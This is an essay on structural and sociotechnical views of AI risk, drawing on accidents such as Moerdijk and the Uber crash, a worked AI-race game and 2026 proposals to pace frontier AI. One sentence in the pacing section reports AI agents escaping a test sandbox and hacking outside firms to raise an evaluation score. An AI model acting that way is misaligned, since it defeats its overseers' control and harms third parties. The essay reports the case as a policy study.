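# Structural and sociotechnical views of AI risk

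## Why safety can depend on more than the AI model

Structural and sociotechnical views of AI risk hold that harm from artificial intelligence can depend not only on the AI system but also on the people who use it, the organisations that build and deploy it, and the incentives they all face. A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations and technology that together produce an outcome, such as a hospital and the software that schedules its patients. These views are usually contrasted with technical alignment, which is research on making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the values that its designers intend. Alignment researchers work mainly on the model itself, training it to behave as intended and testing whether the training worked.

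Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse should also ask how AI changes the incentives and environments in which people make decisions. Lazar and Nelson argued for treating AI safety as a sociotechnical problem in a 2023 editorial in *Science*. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that testing cover three levels: the model, the people using it and the society around them.

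The idea that a system can cause harm even when its parts work as intended is older than AI, and a chemical plant illustrates it well.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes through the accident step by step, working from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation. (Nancy Leveson is an engineer at MIT, and much of the sociotechnical writing on AI leans on her work.)

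Shell had stopped the plant briefly to replace the catalyst pellets in the reactors, and operators were starting it up again. As part of the restart, they warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the pellets, which gave off gas and raised the pressure. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, the tower that burns off waste gas. The system was designed to do this because liquid must not enter the flare, but closing the line also trapped the gas. The heating continued, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst. The blast and the burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

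No physical safety device failed, on Leveson's reading, until the vessels themselves gave way.

The control system, which engineers had configured for normal running, gave the operators almost no help during the start-up. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat when, in hindsight, there was already too much. Alarms and pressure swings seemed normal for a restart, and the operators did not respond to the alarms or use the manual trip switches.

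There were also problems outside the control room. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell installations, though without an explosion. Operators who lacked the necessary experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Dutch regulators were short of resources and relied on the company to find its own shortcomings. Their annual inspections checked that the right procedures existed on paper and included a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

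Staff at Moerdijk did not properly follow Shell's own procedures for managing change, so human failure can be found in that accident. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson (2011) describes in *Engineering a Safer World*, is a clearer example of an accident in which no component failed. The spacecraft's landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut off the engines and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

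### Failure and control

Traditional safety engineering explains an accident as a chain of failures, in which parts do not perform their intended functions. Analysts list the ways each part can fail and estimate how often it will. Engineers then add backup parts, wider safety margins or barriers to break the chain. The method assumes that parts behave in operation much as they do in testing, and that their interactions are simple enough to consider separately. These assumptions were often accurate enough for older electromechanical systems, and component failures still cause many accidents.

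But the method improves reliability, which is a different property from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Suppose Shell had installed a second, identical flare protection system at Moerdijk as a backup. The protection would have been more reliable, but the plant would have been no safer because the backup would have closed the same line for the same reason.

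System safety is the branch of safety engineering that traces accidents to interactions across a whole system as well as to broken parts. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The engineer starts from a hazard, writes down the constraint that prevents it, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor, and asks who or what enforces that constraint. This controller may be a person, software, a manager or a government inspectorate. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process's state, and a way to observe that state.

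The Moerdijk operators had a goal, but their mental model was wrong because they believed a runaway reaction was impossible. They also had a poor view of what was happening in the reactor. The gas vent to the flare, an important means of relieving the pressure, had closed and had no automatic reset.

In this vocabulary, feedback is information from a process that lets the controller correct its model of that process. The operators turned up the heat and needed to know what it was doing, but they could not find out because hotspots were forming away from the sensors. Higher up, the incidents at other Shell sites were also feedback about the catalyst, yet the people who analysed hazards at Moerdijk went on believing it was inert. Leveson cannot tell from the accident report whether these people never heard about the incidents or thought the incidents did not apply to their plant.

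The case also illustrates emergence. An emergent property belongs to a whole and has no meaning for a part taken alone. Closing the flare line is safe when a vessel holds too much liquid and dangerous when gas is building up behind it, so inspecting the valve alone can't establish whether it is safe. Leveson's example is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but not equally safe to fire. Chemistry and the plant's drawings fully explain the Moerdijk accident in hindsight, but it is hard to think of examining how the parts combine beforehand.

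Leveson's best evidence that the control view finds more hazards comes from a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified team studied it using HAZOP, the standard method in the process industry, which searches for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but did not notice that a valve cutoff was missing, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, applied STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's control model, to the same design documents. It found the problem with less than half the people and time. The result is striking, but it covers only one plant, and Leveson, who reported it, invented STPA. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning.

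People have long disagreed about whether adding controls makes a system safer or just makes it more complicated and causes new accidents. The second view is associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow. The Moerdijk accident gives it some support, because the device that trapped the gas was itself a safety control. Leveson's side replies that a new control helps when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, and that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still.

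### Models as components

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes.) They argue that a model is one component of a system, and that benchmark results for accuracy, bias or alignment describe only that component. They consider such results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They think most alignment work also concerns the component, although they accept that conformity to human values could be defined for a whole system.

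One of their examples is a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used each patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities outside the model, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it. Engineers distinguish verification, checking whether they built the system correctly, from validation, checking whether it was the right system to build. A model like this one could forecast costs very accurately and pass every verification test but still direct care to the wrong people.

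A sceptic can fairly answer that the cure for this badly chosen target is to train the model on a better one. But nobody could have found the fault by studying how accurately the model predicted costs, because finding it required knowing who gets to spend money on healthcare in America.

Kroll and colleagues are less persuasive when they reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Nothing in the accident record requires that, and a hazard analysis begins with whatever losses people want to avoid, which could include losing control of a powerful AI system. Kroll and colleagues are more careful about method. They leave open whether Leveson's techniques need to change for AI models, which get much of their behaviour from data, whereas engineers specify most machines by procedure. They also warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed such an analysis,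 when the analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts drew.

### Where the ideas come from

The vocabulary of wholes and parts owes much to the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. In *General System Theory by Bertalanffy*, the International Society for the Systems Sciences summarises the idea that many phenomena make sense only as organised wholes, whose properties arise from the relations among their components. Von Bertalanffy (1950), in *An Outline of General System Theory*, held that similar laws appear in different sciences because certain principles apply to systems in general. He also distinguished closed systems, which settle into equilibrium, from open systems, which exchange things with their surroundings and can lose their balance as a result.

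The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, began studying Britain's newly nationalised mines in 1949. Productivity was lagging behind mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that small groups of men in its Haighmoor seam swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Their output was high and they had few accidents. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" working had split the job into single tasks under coercive supervision. Trist concluded that performance and job satisfaction depend on the fit between people and equipment, and that researchers should study the two as one system. In *Socio-Technical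 Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later applied the idea to Durham pits with differing levels of mechanisation.

Trist reports that a 1950 paper by von Bertalanffy on open systems influenced both the theory and the fieldwork behind the sociotechnical concept, which was then taking shape. Leveson names von Bertalanffy and Norbert Wiener, who worked on control and communication, as founders of the systems theory she uses. For safety in particular, she credits American aerospace engineers of the 1950s, who worked on missiles and military aircraft, and the later work of Jens Rasmussen in Europe.

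Among the texts on AI, the paper by Weidinger and colleagues cites Leveson directly for the move from judging components to judging systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead take "structure" from social science, where it contrasts with "agency", the choices of individual actors. The structural and sociotechnical accounts are therefore similar but have different origins.

### The same model at a different risk

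Engineers have a standard definition of risk, and it shows exactly where a model's surroundings come in. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk is a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, …, N

Each *s* is a scenario that could happen, *p* is its likelihood, and *x* is its consequence. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, gives the same definition and notes that analysts often add one more scenario, number N+1, to cover everything they have not thought of. The runaway reaction at Moerdijk belonged in scenario N+1.

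The next example keeps the AI model fixed. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) discusses a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether, within the next 200 seconds, leaking gas will pass the concentration at which it can burn. The warning gives operators a chance to act before an automatic emergency shutdown.

The list of scenarios depends on the operators in the control room. Months of reliable warnings can make poorly trained operators complacent, which adds a scenario where the model gives a correct warning and nobody acts on it. The consequences depend on where the ship is, since a fire beside a full ferry could harm more people than one at an empty quay.

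Suppose, using invented figures, that the model misses one dangerous leak in a hundred and that the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred when needed. If these failures are independent, both will miss about one leak in 10,000. If the shutdown is out of service for a week, the rate for that week rises a hundredfold, to one in a hundred, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model and the shutdown rely on the same faulty sensor, their failures aren't independent, and the estimate of one in 10,000 is too low. A test of the model alone would give the same score in all of these cases.

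Flehmig and colleagues think the standard formula is deficient because it has no term for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. They propose multiplying the triplets by a number between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when a good fit lowers the risk and above 1 when a bad fit raises it. They are right that analysts tend to count hardware and forget training, but the formula can already account for training, since an untrained operator changes which scenarios belong on the list and how likely they are. An analyst who has accounted for this and then applies the multiplier will count the same weakness twice. Flehmig and colleagues also leave open how to combine the measurements that would produce the number. A more complete list of scenarios looks like the better fix.

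## How incentives and competition create AI risk

Much of what went wrong at Moerdijk happened before anyone raised the temperature. Nobody had repeated the catalyst tests, and the regulators were short of resources. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point about AI in 2019, when analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both accounts tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain, and policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

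In their structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look further back in the causal chain, at how AI changes the incentives and environments that in turn shape decisions about AI. They draw a comparison with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped to spread a war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but any contribution they made did not come from malfunction or misuse.

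### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Their main example of AI changing a structure is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate. Submarines and hidden missiles serve this purpose because an enemy cannot find them all. Some analysts fear that AI will improve data collection and processing so much that one state could track and destroy another's forces.

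A state that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, while it still had weapons to use. That incentive would exist even if the state were not aggressive and no AI were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that nobody yet knows how plausible the scenario is. They see the same pressure in cyber operations, where states would have more reason to break into each other's networks first if AI helped attackers more than defenders.

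### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to show that structure also affects AI. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

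Investigators had released only preliminary findings by then. Fortune (2018) reported that the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the automatic braking was disabled. The final report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and complicates their account.

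Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if this would still prevent a crash. By the end of that second, braking hard could no longer prevent the crash. The commentators who had first blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right.

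The car also had Volvo's emergency brakes, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, these brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for disabling them: the two radar systems used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash.

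The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as further factors. The board did not mention rival companies or a new chief executive in its statement of cause.

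The investigation strongly supports organisational causes but does not confirm the competitive ones. Its closest evidence for competitive causes is that Uber went from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, did call the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

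### Would one actor's change of behaviour matter?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that the structural perspective is useful when the level of risk would have stayed about the same even if one actor had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

The Uber case shows that whether changing one actor's behaviour would reduce risk depends on which actor and which risk one has in mind. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, so one person's behaviour could well have saved Herzberg. But in the eleven months to February 2018 Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Replacing one operator would therefore have done little to reduce risk across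 the fleet. Uber could do much more, and after the crash it restored the second operator, installed cameras that detect inattention and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

An example with invented numbers makes the test clearer. Two developers are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The winner gains 100, but if there is a disaster, each developer loses 100 and neither gets the prize. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. The risk of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 25% if the winner was fast.

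| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 42.5 | 42.5 | 5% |
| A fast, B careful | 44.5 | −13.5 | 23% |
| A careful, B fast | −13.5 | 44.5 | 23% |
| Both fast | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25% |

When A and B are both careful, each expects to gain 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 from the prize and lose 5 to disasters, for a net of 42.5. When only A is fast, the risk of disaster rises to 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%. A then expects 0.9 × 0.75 × 100 − 23 = 44.5, and B expects 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 − 23 = −13.5.

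Each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 44.5 rather than 42.5 if the other is careful, and 12.5 rather than −13.5 if the other is fast. Both therefore go fast and get 12.5 each, although each would have got 42.5 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the position of real AI companies.

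If one of the two fast developers turns careful, the risk of disaster falls only from 25% to 23%, because the other one will probably win. This is the situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe have in mind. The test gives a different answer when both developers start out careful, since the risk rises from 5% to 23% if one of them turns fast. One developer's choice therefore matters much more in a careful industry than in a reckless one.

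*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a richer model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams or more enmity (how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds the system safely) can make the race more dangerous. Enmity also matters in the two-developer example. If each developer valued a rival's safe win at 6 instead of 0, being careful would be the best reply to a careful rival.

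"Racing to the Precipice" also finds, more surprisingly, that risk can rise when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that knows its rivals are close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team with a comfortable lead does not. Monitoring that reveals how far along each company is could therefore increase the risk, even if monitoring their precautions would reduce it.

### Penalties, trust and safety research

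Suppose a regulator fines each developer 5 for going fast. Against a careful rival, going fast now yields 39.5, less than the 42.5 from being careful, so if both developers are careful, neither wants to switch. Against a fast rival, however, going fast still yields more than being careful (7.5 compared with −13.5). Both outcomes are therefore stable, and a pair that starts out fast will stay fast.

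With these numbers, being careful is the better choice for a developer only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will be careful too. A fine above 26 would remove the need for this assurance, because being careful would then be the better choice whatever its rival did. A regulator can therefore choose between heavy penalties and lighter ones backed by good verification.

Technical research could also remove the dilemma. If it cut the risk of disaster after a fast win to 5%, both developers would still race, but each would expect 42.5, the same as if both were careful. Partial success would make the race less deadly but a slowdown harder to maintain. If the risk fell only to 15%, two fast developers would expect 27.5 each, up from 12.5. But a developer going fast against a careful rival would now expect 62.5, so keeping both careful would require a fine of more than 20.

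Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a similar policy lesson without the arithmetic. They argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky choices, a coordinated shift in behaviour is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. They want social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists who work on AI policy. They also call for shared norms and institutions, which can work only if the parties see the problem in much the same way, agree on limits, can monitor whether everyone keeps to them, and have enough political power to punish anyone who does not. Monitoring and punishment correspond to the assurance and the fine in the example.

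Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this work, though regulators often lack money and expertise. States have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, who said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. The careful developer in the example reasons the same way when it sees the other developer speed up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which show that rivals can sometimes agree.

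### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Seven years later, employees of the AI companies described their own position in much the same terms. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that the automation of AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder noted, they wanted the ability to slow development and did not call for a pause. Laura Weidinger, whose three-level testing framework is also part of this debate, signed the statement and warned of "a mindless race".

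The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on an evaluation. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited that incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his two reasons for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The evaluators would check whether companies keep their safety commitments, which is the assurance the two developers lack. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

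In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better versions of itself without human guidance), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

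Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Real companies can evidently be somewhat more careful without losing everything, which the two-developer example doesn't allow for. Still, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic itself has said that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front.

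Amodei has another answer to the dilemma, a "race to the top". Recruits who choose Anthropic for some safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. In the example, this is a reward for being careful, and any reward above 2 would have the same effect as a small fine. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate".

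Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can bear. Some supporters of regulation share this concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the November plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

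In the two-developer example, a fine that keeps both developers careful raises their payoffs from 12.5 to 42.5, so one would expect companies to welcome a good rule. They would also welcome a rule that helped them act as a cartel, so their enthusiasm doesn't show which kind of rule it is. Better evidence is who writes the rules, who checks compliance and whether outsiders can still challenge the companies. Amodei's plan does fairly well on the last point, since it would generally let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Karpf's question of who should be in charge is still a good one, but it is a stronger reason to make the evaluators and the regulator independent of the companies than to leave the race unregulated.

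Less progress has been made on the international half of the problem. China calls pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could begin pacing domestically and seek international agreement later. They argue that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If they are right, the careful side loses less by moving first than in the example.

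### Is "structural" a kind of risk?

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author advise against treating structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. They see structure primarily as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, so they think it makes no sense to say that some percentage of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how important incentives are as a cause of a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. Their Uber example repeats the story about competitors and wrongly describes the victim as a passenger, but their point doesn't depend on the example. An operator's inattention, a software fault and a company's priorities all contributed to that crash, and any split of the blame into percentages would be arbitrary.

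Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommends their post as a primer but also says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Taken literally, that is the kind of claim the primer warns against. Krueger objects to the dichotomy more than to either word. "Accident" suggests something unforeseeable, when developers may be taking an obvious risk for their own benefit, and "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger expects most of the risk to lie in between, in reckless or negligent deployment by people who don't want a disaster but will accept some chance of one.

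Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, and that it is "structural" that seems to excuse everyone. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between AI systems that do what their designers intended and those that don't. Both replies seem right, but neither undermines Krueger's main point that a choice between accident and misuse has no obvious place for negligence. A comment under *Clarifications* borrows a finer scale from law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and true accident. The scale grades what people knew or should have known, while the structural perspective concerns the pressures they were under. In the two-developer example, a developer who goes fast is knowingly running a 25% risk of disaster and is also responding to bad incentives.

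The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond roughly to misuse and accidents. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and the erosion of human autonomy, are defined by how widely their effects spread. They are easily confused with structural risks, which are defined by their causes. The Uber crash killed one person and was not systemic in this sense, though its causes lay partly in how the company ran its tests. The report counts loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction, even if the developer skipped safety work for fear of a rival. Mass unemployment would be systemic whatever its cause, and also structural if firms automated for fear of falling behind competitors that did.

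## Evaluating AI at the level of model, user and society

The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would have to decide what to test. Weidinger and colleagues propose evaluating AI at three layers. Capability evaluation tests a model or its components apart from real use. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use an AI system, and systemic impact evaluation studies the system's effects on institutions, the economy, society or the environment. Each successive layer covers more of the circumstances that determine whether a capability causes harm.

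Their case study is misinformation. A chatbot's false statement misleads people only if they believe it, and only a great many such statements would erode public trust in the news. Testers therefore need to know how often the model is wrong, who believes it, and what happens when millions of people use it.

### Testing the model

Capability evaluation usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for example, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it has learned from human writing. Other tools check a model's statements against Wikipedia or similar sources. Human annotators can judge answers that no answer key covers, and adversarial testers, or "red teams", try to provoke the model into false or harmful output. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable enough for developers to run throughout training. Weidinger and colleagues give developers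 the main responsibility for capability evaluation because they know the system best, but also want independent auditors to test it.

The accuracy of an AI output is a poor guide to whether it deceives people. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody, while people are often misled by a genuine photograph attached to a false claim, and a check for fabricated images would not flag the photograph. Testers can also measure how realistic an output looks, although some automated scores of realism match human perception poorly, or ask fact-checkers how much the output would matter just before an election. But whether people believe a claim also depends on what they already think, whether they trust the source and where they come across it.

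### Testing people with the model

Human interaction evaluation always needs human participants. In a behavioural experiment, researchers might show people true and false claims written by an AI system and see which they believe, or measure whether a conversation with the system shifts their political views. User research examines a particular product through interviews or by watching people work with it. Passive monitoring tracks how people use a system after release. The companies that build applications are best placed to do much of this work, since they design the products and often hold the usage data.

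Such experiments can reveal effects that a designer would not expect. Labelling some items as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabelled items, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Labels could therefore make people doubt every labelled item and still leave them worse informed overall.

Evaluation at this layer also has limits. Laboratory experiments isolate causes well, but they are artificial, usually small, and often rely on educated participants from rich countries. Monitoring covers real use but rarely shows cause and effect. Both methods follow individual users, so they can miss what happens when a whole society adopts a system.

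### Measuring effects on society

A systemic impact evaluation of misinformation might track public trust in the media, or measure how much of the news people see is synthetic and false. Researchers can study a pilot release in a single hospital or firm, assess the effects of a system already in wide use, or forecast a system's effects from those of a comparable technology. Weidinger and colleagues think governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to run these evaluations, because they have specialist knowledge, public data and a reason to consider long-term effects. However, a national survey can't easily isolate the effect of one company's chatbot, because trust in the media rises and falls for many reasons.

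The layers overlap. A red-teamer who records how hard it was to get a model to write a false news story is both testing the model and studying a person's experience of using it. Society also affects the model, since the opinions of the people who label training data shape how it behaves.

The layers do not have to be evaluated in order. While a developer tests a model's accuracy, psychologists can study what makes false claims persuasive, and economists can study how an earlier technology affected newspapers. Before release, though, researchers studying the systemic layer have only forecasts and evidence from pilots or similar technologies. They can measure a new system's effect on public trust only once people are using it.

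### The same score in two products

Weidinger and colleagues point out that a factual error may matter more in a product that supplies news than in one that helps with creative writing. As a hypothetical example, suppose two products run the same model, with the same capability score. The model gets 4% of its answers wrong, and each product gives a million answers a day, so each produces 40,000 errors a day. Editors using the first product, a newsroom tool, catch 90% of the errors and miss 4,000, while users of the second, a public chatbot, believe 60% of them, or 24,000.

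To reduce the number of errors users believe to 4,000 by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the chatbot's error rate from 4% to about 0.67%. The developer could get the same result with the existing model by changing the product so that users believed only 10% of the errors.

A more accurate model can lead to more errors getting through. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 2%, which raises its capability score. If the editors become less careful because they now seldom find mistakes, and catch only 75% of them, the newsroom lets through 5,000 errors a day instead of 4,000.

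Evaluating the two products at the level of society can reverse their ranking, because each chatbot error reaches one user, while a newspaper has many readers. If 100 people read each of the newsroom's original 4,000 errors and one in ten believes it, 40,000 people come away misinformed, compared with 24,000 for the chatbot. The editors' work is still valuable, but counting the errors they miss isn't enough to show which product misleads more people.

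### What evaluators have tested

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The term "context gap" refers to the scarcity of the last two kinds.

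Much of the same team then ran a more systematic search for evaluations, reported in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for terms covering kinds of risk, names of models and words such as "audit" and "impact assessment". They also read the technical documents for the major models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They included publications from between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that reported an evaluation of an actual generative AI system. They coded more than 200 evaluations by method, area of risk, type of output (text, images, audio or video) and how much context each took into account.

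Rauh and colleagues found the context gap again. It was narrower for some risks, such as economic and environmental harm and the loss of human autonomy, while work on several others was almost entirely about the model. They attribute the gap partly to habit, since AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks. Access probably matters too, because outsiders can query a company's model over the internet but can't inspect its training data or filters.

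Counts like these cover published evaluations, and they include a benchmark once whether every laboratory runs it weekly or nobody has used it since publication. The three layers also do not need equal numbers of evaluations, because every new model needs fresh capability tests, whereas one good study of how people respond to false captions may hold for many models. The gap is most worrying where a risk depends heavily on users or institutions that hardly anyone has studied.

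In a newer count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. They deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society, so their results can't show whether the context gap has closed. The results do show that developers' own reporting was sparse, and declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless these helped to sell the product or comply with a rule. A better benchmark won't solve this, because it is an incentive problem of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

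### Simulated users

Current evaluations have begun to address the user as well as the model. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, on topics such as learning, health, privacy and emotional dependence. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Another AI model played a teenage or adult user and pressed for the behaviour under test, and a further model judged the result.

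The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually supplied the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so a test for fabricated sources alone would have recorded good behaviour.

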